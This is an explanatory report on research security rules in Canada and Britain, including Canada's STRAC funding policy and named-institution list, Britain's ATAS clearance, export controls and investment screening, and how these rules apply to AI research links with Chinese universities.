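# Research security rules in Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan and their effect on Chinese AI

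## What are research security rules, and what are they meant to prevent?

Research security rules are the funding conditions, visa checks, export licences and contract reviews that governments use to try to stop foreign states from stealing, misusing or steering research at domestic universities. Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan have all introduced or tightened such rules since about 2020. Few of the rules mention China by name, but most of the debate is about Chinese universities, and artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most disputed fields.

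The four countries are middle powers, meaning they have scientific and diplomatic influence but are not superpowers. Their size limits what they can expect a ban to achieve, since a Chinese researcher who loses a partner in Toronto may find another in Munich or Singapore.

The G7 (2022), a group of rich democracies that includes Canada, Britain and Japan but not Australia, agreed a working definition of research security. It covers identifying risks to research from states, militaries, their proxies and criminal groups, and protecting its inputs, methods and results from interference and misappropriation. *European research security* (James, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven European countries that drew on more than 85 interviews, found that national definitions vary. The G7 governments also warned that disproportionate measures can discourage good collaborations, and that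 measures focused on researchers of particular ethnicities can lead to racial profiling.

Governments reported 250 research security initiatives in 2025, almost ten times as many as in 2018, according to *Why research security is back on policy agendas* (2025), an article from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The number of countries with such measures rose from 12 to 41 over the same period.

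### AI departments and defence laboratories on one campus

Dual-use research has both civilian and military applications. It is common in AI, where a method that helps a delivery drone avoid a tree can also help a military drone find a vehicle. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly. Northeastern University London's *Export Control Guidance* (2025) defines dual-use items as those that people can adapt for civil or military purposes and that also meet specified technical standards. Much AI research is therefore dual-use in the everyday sense but does not appear on any control list.

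China's policy for exploiting this overlap is military-civil fusion, under which civilian and military institutions share technology and people. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defence agenda, and it now emphasises bringing civilian technology to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues judge that its goals for the defence sector have not changed.

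*China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes how this reaches universities. China's defence industry agency, SASTIND, signs a "joint construction" agreement with the ministry or province that runs a university. It then pays for defence-related research, supports new defence laboratories and helps the university join military projects. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities, with 57 of them from the last five years of that period. A university also needs a security credential, which comes in three tiers, to work on classified weapons projects. More than 150 universities held one by November 2017.

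A Chinese civilian university can host a defence laboratory while its AI department admits students, publishes at open conferences and looks for foreign partners. A visitor to the department may never learn about the laboratory's work. Joske found more than 160 defence-focused laboratories in civilian universities, many with official English names that omit the word "defence".

The share of research devoted to defence varies a great deal from one university to another. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep roots in the arms industry, spent about half of their research budgets on defence when Joske wrote. At the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, the share was about 30% in 2015. Joske adds that barriers remain between the military and the rest of Chinese society, and that the military has not drawn in all universities equally.

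Sometimes the same team does both civilian and military work. A vice president of Tsinghua University described one such team, led by the computer scientist Zhang Bo, in a 2018 article translated in CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). According to the article, the team had an international reputation in language understanding and had won all three titles in a Google competition. It had also taken on a military project on human-machine combat worth over 100 million yuan, about $15 million. The vice president was writing to show Tsinghua's devotion to a national strategy and had good reason to emphasize the military work, but the claim about the project is specific.

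More recent figures suggest that leading civilian universities do some military AI work, but only a small amount as far as public records go. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of them and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated "low risk", won five. Among contracts with a published value, the average for a research institution was about $161,000. The data exclude classified contracts, so the true total is higher.

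This makes it hard to list the institutions to avoid. CRSI (2026), an American research security group, concedes that telling a designated Chinese defence laboratory from other laboratories that support defence research may be "a semantic exercise". A government that lists only the designated laboratories will miss teams like Zhang Bo's, but listing the whole of Tsinghua shuts out one of the world's main centres of civilian AI research.

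### What passes through a research link

Three kinds of link between universities matter most for these rules: co-authorship, funding or in-kind support, and visiting and student positions.

When researchers in two countries write a paper together, the finished paper is usually public, so the PLA can read it whether or not a Canadian helped to write it. But a co-author gets things before publication that other readers don't, including early drafts, failed experiments, unreleased code and data, and months of conversation. British export law also distinguishes between unpublished and published work. According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, a researcher needs a licence to send controlled, unpublished work abroad, even for peer review, but not once the work is published.

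Funding runs the other way, from a Chinese body to a laboratory in the host country. Support can also be in kind, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) defines as including equipment, materials, laboratory space, software and databases. In return, a funder can gain influence over research questions, early access to results and sometimes places for its own staff. For example, a Chinese military electronics company agreed to back a Sydney research centre that would also train the company's employees.

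Visiting and student positions put a person inside the laboratory for months or years. They are the main channel for tacit knowledge, the know-how that published papers do not convey. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people acquire it by working with more experienced colleagues, and usually need some of it even to interpret written instructions. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews similar evidence that firms gain technical know-how by hiring engineers from better-informed rivals. Both papers concern companies and workplaces, so applying them to a doctoral student in Melbourne or Osaka is only a reasonable guess.

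How much do machine-learning papers leave out? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, give a partial answer. They borrow three categories from Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's results:

- Relational knowledge is detail that authors skip because they assume the reader knows the earlier work.
- Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for what will run and what will break.
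- Collective knowledge is the stock of habits and training tricks that a whole research community shares.

Li and colleagues then built a software agent to recover all three from public material. It studies the code of related papers, runs its own version and fixes it using the error messages and scores, and collects common practices from groups of similar papers. On 40 recent papers, the agent's versions performed within about 10% of the official code on average.

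So a capable outsider can rebuild much of what a machine-learning paper omits without a visiting position. This conclusion has limits. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions an agent can recover once it has related code, test runs and the community's wider practice, so their measure excludes anything only one team knows. Repeated trial and error is affordable on a benchmark task, but a single failed run on the largest models can cost millions of dollars.

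The same paper shows how ordinary these links are. Its author list includes a statistician at Boston University alongside researchers at Tsinghua, Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.

### What a frontier AI model takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, and the work of building them. A developer needs four things.

Computing power is the most expensive input to a frontier model. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and developers buy these chips from a handful of suppliers or rent them from cloud companies. Algorithms are the model's design and the method for training it. Researchers have published many of the basic ideas, but the leading companies now keep their best refinements secret. Data includes huge quantities of text, code and images for the main training run, followed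 by smaller, more expensive sets of worked examples and graded tasks that teach the model to be useful. Developers also need skilled people who can keep a training run from failing across thousands of chips and can tell which results from small experiments will hold at a hundred times the scale.

University links contribute to some of these inputs much more than others. A foreign professor can contribute to algorithms and train people, and some joint projects also produce specialised data. The links provide little computing power, because even if a visitor gets time on the host's machines, a university cluster is usually tiny next to a frontier developer's. Few people on campuses have experience of training AI models at the largest scale, since most of that work happens inside companies.

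Chinese universities can still pass on what they learn. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article in ASPI's own publication, The Strategist, reports that China's top technology companies are sponsoring new research centres on campuses. A good idea from a joint project can therefore quickly reach a company that might use it.

### Denying knowledge to the military, or slowing Chinese AI

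People defend research security rules for two different purposes, which are often conflated in debate. One is to keep Chinese military and security bodies from gaining useful knowledge, and the other is to slow down China's frontier AI as a whole.

Governments say the rules have a military purpose. Canada's policy targets institutions linked to military, national defence or state security bodies, and it warns that AI knowledge could be put to military and surveillance uses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada adds that work in a sensitive field "is not a concern on its own" unless a researcher has ties to an institution of concern, which suggests that the policy is not meant to hold back Chinese AI in general. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), a security clearance for some foreign students and researchers, exists to stop transfers that could support advanced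 conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction, according to the UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*.

The G7 and the OECD both include economic security in their definitions of research security, and a government that worries about economic security may well be thinking about industrial rivalry. Still, protecting a university's inventions from theft is a much more modest goal than holding back another country's industry.

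The goal of slowing China down is easier to find in think-tank writing, most of it American. Michelle Nie and Daniel Remler of CNAS, for instance, argue that Washington should extend America's lead in AI by expanding its technology protections. They write about export controls, and their argument does not depend on what happens in universities.

The two purposes are understandably mixed up because a general AI model is itself dual-use. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to improve decision-making in drone swarms, according to a patent filing that CTech describes from Reuters reporting. Anyone who wants the PLA to have worse software therefore has a reason to want DeepSeek to have worse models. But a rule against working with Beihang would not prevent such use, because Beihang can use DeepSeek's models without a foreign partner.

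Each purpose also has to be judged by different evidence. If a drone laboratory in Harbin lost its only Canadian collaborator and its work suffered, the rule would have achieved Canada's stated purpose, even if it did not delay any Chinese frontier model. Continued improvement in Chinese chatbots would not show that the rule had failed.

### The four types of instrument

The rules in the four countries come in four types:

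- Funding conditions withhold public grants from projects whose researchers have barred ties, as in Canada, which works from one list of sensitive fields and another of foreign institutions.
- Visa or entry clearance makes some foreign students and researchers pass a security check before they study or work in sensitive subjects, and Britain's ATAS includes AI among them.
- Export control requires a licence before anyone sends listed technology abroad, and that can include unpublished know-how.
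- Review of institutional agreements lets a government examine, and sometimes cancel, the deals that its universities sign with foreign partners, as Australia's can.

Each type of rule applies at a different point. In Britain, for example, Northeastern University London tells its staff that ATAS deals with people entering the country, export control deals with knowledge leaving it, and clearance under one does not satisfy the other.

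Countries also disagree about what counts as an export. Japan and some others count transfers of controlled technology to certain people inside the country, which lawyers call deemed exports, but Britain does not. Japan's trade ministry, METI, clarified the scope of its rule in *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021), so some transfers from a university to its own researchers now need attention. Kyushu University's *Deemed Export* describes the test as whether a foreign party has such strong influence over a resident that teaching the resident is virtually the same as teaching the foreign party.

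None of the four types of rules bans co-authorship itself. Two professors who write a paper together by email, with no public grant, visa, controlled technology or agreement between their universities, fall outside all of them.

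## What does Canada's 2024 policy forbid, and what does it still allow?

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) restricts federal research funding. Since May 1, 2024, the main federal funders will not pay for a university project that aims to advance a listed technology if anyone working on it has a current tie to a listed foreign institution. Both conditions must hold, so a historian with a post at a Chinese military university can still win a federal grant to study medieval trade. The policy also does not stop a machine-learning professor from writing papers with colleagues at that university if the work is not part of a covered grant.

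### From company partners to university ties

In May 2020, Canada's intelligence agencies warned that foreign intelligence services were targeting Canadian COVID-19 research, and by February 2021 the agencies had extended the warning to other fields, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress Report on the Implementation of Canada's National Security Guidelines*. The government first responded in July 2021 with the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which cover federal grants that involve a private-sector partner.

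Funders apply the 2021 Guidelines case by case. Applicants fill in a form with questions about the research and the partner, and propose ways to reduce any risks. If the funder is worried, it refers the application to Public Safety Canada, the federal security ministry. According to Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada's Research Security Capacity*, the ministry then sends the file to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, to the signals intelligence agency, or to both. The funder uses the resulting assessment to decide whether to approve the grant, attach conditions or refuse it.

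The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) was the first funder to apply the Guidelines, in its Alliance programme for joint projects with outside partners. The University of Waterloo's *National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships* page now lists six programmes at the three federal granting agencies that require the form, the most recent of which began requiring it in December 2025.

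Under the Guidelines, a university team with no company partner never had to fill in the form, even if one of its members also worked at a university run by the PLA. On February 14, 2023, three ministers announced a second rule to close this gap. The funders would refuse any grant for research in a sensitive area if a researcher on the project had ties to an institution connected to the military or security bodies of a foreign state that posed a risk to Canada.

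Researchers then waited eleven months to learn which areas and institutions the ministers meant. The government announced the STRAC policy on January 16, 2024, and the granting agencies published their own rules for applying it on March 28, according to NSERC, SSHRC and CIHR's *Implementation of the STRAC Policy* (2024). The policy came with a list of technologies and a list of institutions. It covers only research that aims to advance a listed technology, which is narrower than the ministers' earlier announcement about "conducting research" in a sensitive area. Universities Canada, which represents the universities, welcomed the "clarity", Global News reported.

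Under the 2021 Guidelines, an applicant with a risky partner can offer safeguards and may still get funding. The newer STRAC policy accepts no safeguards, so the application fails unless the researcher ends the tie or leaves the project.

### Does the grant aim to advance a listed technology?

The applicant first determines whether the project falls within the Sensitive Technology Research Areas, a list published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. The list has 11 categories, including quantum technology, robotics and life sciences. A project counts only if it matches a sub-category, except in advanced weapons, which has no sub-categories and covers any research that advances the technology.

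The category for artificial intelligence and big data has six sub-categories:

- machine learning, including deep learning and neural networks
- natural language processing, the field behind chatbots and machine translation
- computer vision
- data science and big data technology
- AI chips
- digital twins, which are virtual models of physical objects that predict how the objects will behave

A grant "aims to advance" a listed technology if the research is meant to produce knowledge that contributes to progress in developing it. The policy does not cover research that only uses the technology. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who uses AI to sort data. If that researcher makes an advance in AI along the way, they must report it to the funder and should not continue that part of the work until the funder approves. When a grant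 pays for several projects and only one advances a listed technology, the policy covers the whole grant.

Researchers have good reason to complain that these fields are too broad. "Machine learning" describes most of what a modern AI department does, and the list does not distinguish between a theorem about how neural networks generalise and a method for picking out vehicles in drone footage. It also has no threshold for computing power or model size, so a doctoral student's experiment on a single graphics card counts the same as work on a very large model.

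The government replies that the sub-categories already narrow the field, that merely using a technology is exempt, and that the two lists only apply together. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada "strongly encouraged" research in these same areas with like-minded partners. The reply is fair for most applicants, because a team with no ties to a listed institution only has to sign a form if it declares its project sensitive. But it does not help a team that has such a tie, because whether it gets the grant then depends on the classification.

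The line between using and advancing AI is also hard to draw in applied work. A hospital group that adapts an existing vision model to read X-rays is using AI. If the model performs badly and the group invents a better way to train it, the group has probably advanced machine learning. The official advice is that researchers know their own work best and should lean towards caution. They can also ask their university's research security staff, who can pass hard cases to the Research Security Centre at Public Safety Canada.

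### Does anyone on the team have a current tie?

If the policy covers a grant, the funder then checks people for two kinds of tie to listed institutions. The first is affiliation with an institution that employs them, appoints them or hosts their research. The second is funding or in-kind support, so a professor who accepts time on a listed university's computing cluster has a tie even if they receive no money.

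The rule covers everyone who works on the funded research, including students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, and it lasts for the life of the grant. A person with a listed tie cannot join the team partway through unless they end the tie first.

The policy does not count past ties. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of an undergraduate who once studied or worked at a listed institution, has left, and has no formal obligation to return. That student raises no concern. But a student on leave from a listed university, or one under contract to take a job there, may not count as having left.

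The government also set several limits on what the policy reaches:

- Scholarships, fellowships and internships are outside it, and so are grants that go only to colleges. College staff must comply if they join a university-led team.
- Grants that were already running when the policy arrived are exempt, unless the researchers apply for an extension with new money.
- Foreign talent programmes, which recruit scientists abroad, do not count in themselves. They count if they bring a post at a listed institution or support from one.
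- The lists are not meant to guide student admissions, and excluding someone from a project because of their ethnicity or country of origin is, in the government's words, "a discriminatory and unacceptable practice".

Other bodies now use the policy's lists to restrict some of the research it still allows. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research internships, asks applicants whether they have ties to listed organisations and whether their work advances a listed technology, and those who answer yes to both can be ineligible, according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update*. Some provinces also have their own research security rules, which do not always match the federal ones.

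### Which Chinese institutions are on the list?

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (January 2024 edition) lists 103 organizations: 85 in China, 12 in Iran and six in Russia. The University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)* page still gave the total as 103 in March 2026.

OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions and similar lists, shows a different total of 156 entities on its *Named Research Organizations* page, probably because it stores some aliases as separate entries. For example, it has an entry for the "Changsha Institute of Technology", which on the Canadian list is only another name for the National University of Defense Technology.

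Even 103 slightly overstates the number of separate institutions, because four of the entries also appear as aliases of a fifth, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The government can revise the list at any time, and the version in force when a researcher submits an application applies to it, so applicants have to check the official page rather than rely on these totals.

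The list is meant to cover the universities, institutes and laboratories that pose the highest risk to Canada's national security because of direct or indirect connections with military, defence or state security bodies. Public Safety Canada drew it up with experts from other departments. The published version gives names and aliases but no reasons, scores or threshold, so a university cannot work out why one institution is on the list and a similar one is not. The government calls the policy "country-agnostic" and could in principle add an institution from anywhere, but more than four in five entries are Chinese.

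Most of the 85 Chinese entries are military, police or state security academies and institutes, such as the Navy Submarine Academy and the Railway Police College. Few Canadian AI researchers would have worked with them. The entries that matter for AI are about 15 civilian universities and a handful of research institutes. The universities include all of the Seven Sons of National Defence, such as Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Institute of Technology. They also include the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and Tianjin, Sichuan and Hunan universities. The list includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology but not its Institute of Automation in Beijing, a large AI centre.

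Many of China's strongest AI universities are also absent from the list: Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). At USTC, the government listed only a physics laboratory on the Hefei campus. It listed no laboratory at Tsinghua or Shanghai Jiao Tong, although both have won AI contracts from the PLA.

The STRAC policy's list also omits commercial AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies build China's frontier models, and universities missing from the list train many of their staff, so the policy leaves most of the training and development behind those models unrestricted. This is consistent with its stated aim of denying knowledge to military and security bodies.

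The 2021 Guidelines fill part of the gap. If Alibaba joined a Canadian professor's Alliance project as a partner, the application would need a risk form and could go to the intelligence agencies. But the Guidelines would not apply if an Alibaba engineer only helped to write a paper.

### Signatures, spot checks and penalties

For a covered grant, each researcher with a named role signs an attestation that they have no listed affiliation and receive no listed support. Named roles usually include applicants, co-applicants and collaborators, although the health research agency does not ask its collaborators to sign. Students and staff without a named role do not sign, but they must comply, and the grant holder must make sure they understand the rule before they start work. Each person is responsible for their own attestation, but the lead applicant must take reasonable care not to include someone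 with a known tie.

The funders check whether applicants classified their research correctly and whether the signed statements are true. According to the Government of Canada, they do this twice a year on small random samples of funded grants, selected by application number so that personal details do not affect the choice. The checks happen after the funding decision, so they do not delay it.

To check an attestation, the funder sends Public Safety Canada the researcher's name and main affiliation, the date of the form, and the title and abstract of the grant. If the 2021 Guidelines also apply and the funder has referred the case for a security review, the ministry checks the attestations as part of that review, usually before any money is awarded. A funder can also order a check at any time if it receives information that suggests a breach.

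This system relies heavily on researchers' honesty. Public Safety Canada can probably find a second job that appears on a Chinese university's website, but it will have more trouble finding free computing time or an unadvertised visiting post. Staff pages can also still name people who have left, so the government advises researchers who leave a listed institution to keep a copy of their resignation letter.

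A researcher who makes a false attestation can lose their place on the project. If the funder treats the false attestation as a breach of the rules on responsible conduct of research, it can withhold payments, end the grant, demand the money back, or bar the researcher from federal funding for a period or permanently. The penalty depends on how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and what effect it had. A funder can impose all these penalties by itself, so they have little effect on someone who does not need Canadian federal money.

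### One professor, two co-authors and a student

Papers are the most confusing part of the policy, because the government treats a publication as part of the funded research. Suppose a professor in Toronto has a new NSERC grant to find cheaper ways of training vision models. The grant aims to advance machine learning and computer vision, so the policy covers it, and she signs an attestation. She has two regular co-authors in China, one at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the other at Tsinghua. She also has a doctoral student who took his first degree at Beihang.

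Her Harbin colleague cannot take part in the funded work. If she named him as a collaborator in the application, NSERC would not fund it unless he gave up his post or left the project. Leaving him off the form and adding him to the paper later could still be a breach, because the paper is an activity that the grant supports.

She can still write a paper with him on another subject, such as machine translation, as long as no covered grant pays for it and he has no access to the vision project. The Government of Canada judges eligibility grant by grant, and publishing with someone at a listed institution does not make her affiliated with that institution. But accepting an honorary professorship from Harbin would give her an affiliation, and a summer of research in his laboratory probably would too.

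The government asks for "appropriate safeguards" to keep her colleague out of the funded research. These can protect code and data, but they can do little to stop the professor from drawing on what she learned on the vision project when she talks to him about translation, since the two fields share most of their methods.

Her Tsinghua colleague can join the vision project, see unpublished results and appear on the paper, because Tsinghua is not on the list. If he has a named role, he signs an attestation like everyone else. He would be barred if he also held a part-time post at a listed institution such as the Institute of Computing Technology. The government warns that unlisted institutions may still pose a risk and encourages researchers to look into them, but the policy does not require them to.

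A researcher's university may be stricter than the federal policy. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* for October 6 to 10 mentions an unnamed Canadian institution that began reviewing visiting scholars before hosting them after it discovered attempts to gain access to dual-use research. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* describes a significant rise in requests to vet partners as new rules such as STRAC came in and more staff heard about the university's security office.

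The student can work on the grant because his time at Beihang is over and he has no obligation to go back. He has no named role and does not sign anything. If he accepts a job at Beihang before the project ends, he must stop working on the project at once. His name can still go on the paper for what he did before the move, but if he keeps improving the experiments from Beijing, his involvement may breach the policy.

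The university in Toronto could admit a visiting student who is still doing research at Beihang, and the professor could supervise her on a project without a covered grant, but she could not work on the vision project.

The government makes one more exception, for very large international consortia. Some of these require every paper to list hundreds or thousands of members as authors, including people who had nothing to do with the study. A Canadian with a covered grant can publish under that rule even if some members work at listed institutions, as long as those members took no direct part in the funded research. The exception matters much more in physics than in machine learning, where most papers have far fewer authors.

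### Refusals, delays and a missing report

There are no public figures yet on how often the STRAC policy has stopped a grant. The Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* for 2023-24 said the first results would appear in the next edition, due in late fall 2025. That edition was still missing from the government's index of annual reports on May 3, 2026, and no public copy has been found since. It was also meant to include the results of the random checks, so there are no public figures on false attestations or misclassified grants either.

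The only results available come from the 2021 Guidelines, which differ from STRAC in covering company partners and in leaving room for safeguards. They show very few refusals:

| Outcome of applications under the 2021 Guidelines | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded with the applicant's own plan to reduce risk | 1,029 | 691 |
| Funded with extra safeguards | 1 | 9 |
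| Refused on national security grounds | 32 | 4 |
| Rejected on merit | 567 | 364 |
| Returned for administrative reasons | 110 | 72 |
| Total | 1,739 | 1,140 |

Security refusals were 1.8% of applications in the first period and 0.4% in the second. Applicants were far more likely to fail on scientific merit. All 32 security refusals in the first period may have come in its first year, since the government's earlier progress report also lists 32 refusals among 1,158 applications up to July 2022.

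The annual report is a better source for the totals than the figures that appeared in the press when the government released its lists. Global News reported that the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the total as 36 refusals out of 1,743 requests by November 2023. Both numbers are four higher than the first-period totals, so his total seems to include the four new refusals but leave out hundreds of new applications that the funders did not refuse.

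Refusals fell partly because the mix of grants changed. In the trial phase, intelligence assessments found that 68% of referred cases carried risks no safeguard could fix, according to Public Safety Canada. In 2023-24 the funders referred 24 applications and refused four, or 17%. Ten of the 24 came from a one-off biomedical competition in which the funders refused none on security grounds. They refused four of the 14 Alliance applications, or 29%, which is still a large drop from 68%.

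Applicants also got better at identifying their risks on the form, with about 65% doing so accurately in 2023-24, up from 47% in the first period. Some may have learned to drop a company that looked risky before they applied. That would be a success by the government's standards if the company was a real risk, or a chilling effect if it was harmless. The refusal figures do not show which of these happened.

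Internal documents from before the STRAC launch warned that people might see the policy as aimed at particular ethnic communities. The annual report addresses this concern and found "no discernable impact" on the diversity of Alliance applicants who won funding, because the success rate of those who identified as visible minorities rose from 59% to 70%. But the Guidelines were in force in both periods, so the comparison cannot show what the rules changed. The category also combines Chinese Canadians with every other visible minority, which could hide a fall in one group's success rate.

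NSERC made 74% of its Alliance decisions on time when no security review was necessary, but only 14% (two of 14) when one was. The delays arose mainly because NSERC set its deadlines around scientific review, and the security review, which takes ten weeks, usually began only after the scientific review had finished.

The biomedical competition avoided the problem by sending applications for security review before the scientific review was complete, and the funders made all of its decisions on time. However, four applications went through security review unnecessarily, because they then failed on merit. NSERC instead planned to add the ten weeks to its official timetable, so its figures should improve in later reports even if applicants wait just as long.

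## How does Britain screen research links with China?

Britain relies on several overlapping checks to screen research links with China: security clearance for people, licences for exported knowledge, screening of business deals, conditions on public grants, and a register of work done for foreign states. It publishes no list of foreign universities like Canada's. Different parts of government run the checks, and a joint AI project with a Chinese university may trigger several or none. If it triggers none, the British university decides alone whether to go ahead.

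### Clearance for people

The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, runs the clearance scheme, ATAS. The FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists 38 countries whose citizens are exempt, including all European Union members, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Chinese citizens are not exempt, so they need a certificate before starting a doctorate, certain master's courses, a university research job or an academic visit in a listed subject. The listed subjects include AI, computer science, software engineering and mathematics, according to the UK government.

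ATAS applicants give their past studies, employers, publications and funders, a description of the planned research, and two referees. Officials check this against academic and official records. A degree finished years ago at Beihang University does not count under Canada's policy, but an ATAS official can take it into account. The FCDO does not explain which ties lead to a refusal.

The certificate covers only the research the applicant described. A doctoral student who changes supervisor needs a new one, and so does an employed researcher whose project changes. Someone who is refused must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same subject at the same university, but can apply to a different university immediately.

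In 2025 the FCDO refused about one application in 22, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026):

| ATAS decisions in 2025 | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

Researchers were refused almost twice as often as students, possibly because they work on more sensitive projects or have longer records for officials to object to. The figures don't show the reason, or how many of the refused applicants were Chinese. When an MP asked about refusals of Chinese nationals in 2023, the minister replied that the scheme is "country-agnostic" and that the government does not publish decisions by country, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. "Country-agnostic" is an odd description,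 since the scheme exempts 38 countries by name. Without figures by country, outsiders can't tell how much ATAS restricts Chinese AI researchers in particular.

Most applicants get a decision within the official target of 30 working days, or six weeks. The FCDO received 33,945 applications between January 1 and November 13, 2025, and 670 of them (2%) took longer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). Even a six-week wait can be a problem for a visitor invited at short notice.

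ATAS also leaves some people out:

- A Chinese researcher with a Global Talent visa, a route for leading figures in a field, can take a university research job without a certificate.
- Chinese citizens with permanent residence don't need one, nor do those who also hold a passport from an exempt country.
- The scheme applies only to employers with a licence to sponsor foreign students, so a Chinese engineer can usually join a private AI company in London without ATAS clearance.

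The last gap matters most for frontier AI, since most large-scale training happens inside companies, but it fits the scheme's stated concern with weapons.

### Licences for knowledge that leaves the country

ATAS does not apply to a Chinese partner who stays in China. Export controls may apply if a British professor emails unpublished code to a colleague in Beijing. The Export Control Joint Unit, which brings together the trade, foreign and defence ministries, handles licence applications, and the trade secretary makes the final decision.

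Much AI research is on no control list, so the more important rules for AI are the "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for unlisted technology because of who will use it and for what. In May 2022 the government widened one of these, the military end-use control, which now covers unlisted items meant for the military, police or security forces of certain countries, including China, or for organisations acting on their behalf. A vision model that could go to an ordinary Chinese computer science department without a licence might need one if the department were working for the PLA.

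That is often hard for a professor to know. Universities and companies can ask the government's End-User Advisory Service whether it has concerns about a particular partner. The service completed 9,827 enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern, about one for every nine enquiries. In these letters, the service recommends that the exporter apply for a licence, which the government can then refuse. The letters themselves do not forbid anything.

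Officials cited the military end-use control in 194 licence refusals in 2025, down from 447 in 2023. These totals cover all exporters, and the government does not show how many of the refusals went to universities. Sending controlled technology without a licence is a crime, but courts convicted only two exporters between 2021 and 2025, both of them companies.

Britain has no deemed-export rule, so a professor can generally show a Chinese visitor unpublished work without a licence. This is why ATAS has to check the visitor beforehand. The professor does need a licence to share software or technology for use in weapons of mass destruction. If the visitor later sends controlled material home, that counts as an export.

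### Deals, grants and the foreign influence register

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government examine acquisitions of British organisations and assets, including those made through research links, and impose conditions or block them. The Act applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers, as HEPI (2022), a higher education think tank, points out. A university's assets can include patents, designs and software, and a licence to use them can count as an acquisition.

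The government first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing because the technology had possible military uses. The technology was a camera sensor that processes images on the chip itself, so the case shows how the Act can apply to AI-related research.

AI is also one of the sectors in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company, including a university spinout. A deal made without the required approval is legally void. Notification is voluntary for deals involving licences or patents, but the government can still call them in for review. The Act does not cover ordinary co-authorship, because nobody gains control of anything. In March 2026 a science minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to these powers when an MP asked about Chinese firms gaining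 influence over university inventions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universities* (2026). Narayan also mentioned an official programme that advises young companies on security.

Public funders rely on universities to check research partners. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has required grant holders since 2021 to carry out "appropriate due diligence" on their collaborations, according to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*. In April 2024, UKRI added two conditions on research security and made clear that grant holders must comply with export controls, the investment Act and ATAS. Unlike Canada's funders, UKRI leaves universities to judge whether a partner is too risky.

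The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025, has two tiers. Under the political tier, people must register if any foreign state, including China, directs them to try to influence British politics. Under the enhanced tier, they must register almost any activity that a specified state directs in Britain, which could include research. The government put Russia and Iran on the enhanced tier at the launch but left China off, despite pressure from some MPs, so research directed by China did not have to be registered under that tier.

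A joint AI paper with Tsinghua University therefore does not need to be registered, unless the work is also a political campaign on Beijing's instructions. Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, a legal summary for universities from autumn 2026, lists the scheme only among "other potentially relevant regimes". If ministers moved China to the enhanced tier, universities would have to work out which of their Chinese partners were acting for the state, and a publicly funded Chinese university would be hard to classify.

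### The advice team

Universities can take doubtful cases to the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), which the government set up in 2021 and which began advising in March 2022. By March 2026 it had 19 staff, 13 of them advisers based in five cities, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). The team had worked with more than 155 institutions and handled more than 500 cases, most of which the universities had raised. AI was one of the six topics it advised on most, and export control and the National Security and Investment Act were among the most common issues.

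RCAT can tell a research office which rules apply, suggest safeguards and put the university in touch with the right department. It cannot grant an export licence, clear a visitor or block a contract, and a university that disagrees with its advice can go ahead with a project unless the law prevents it.

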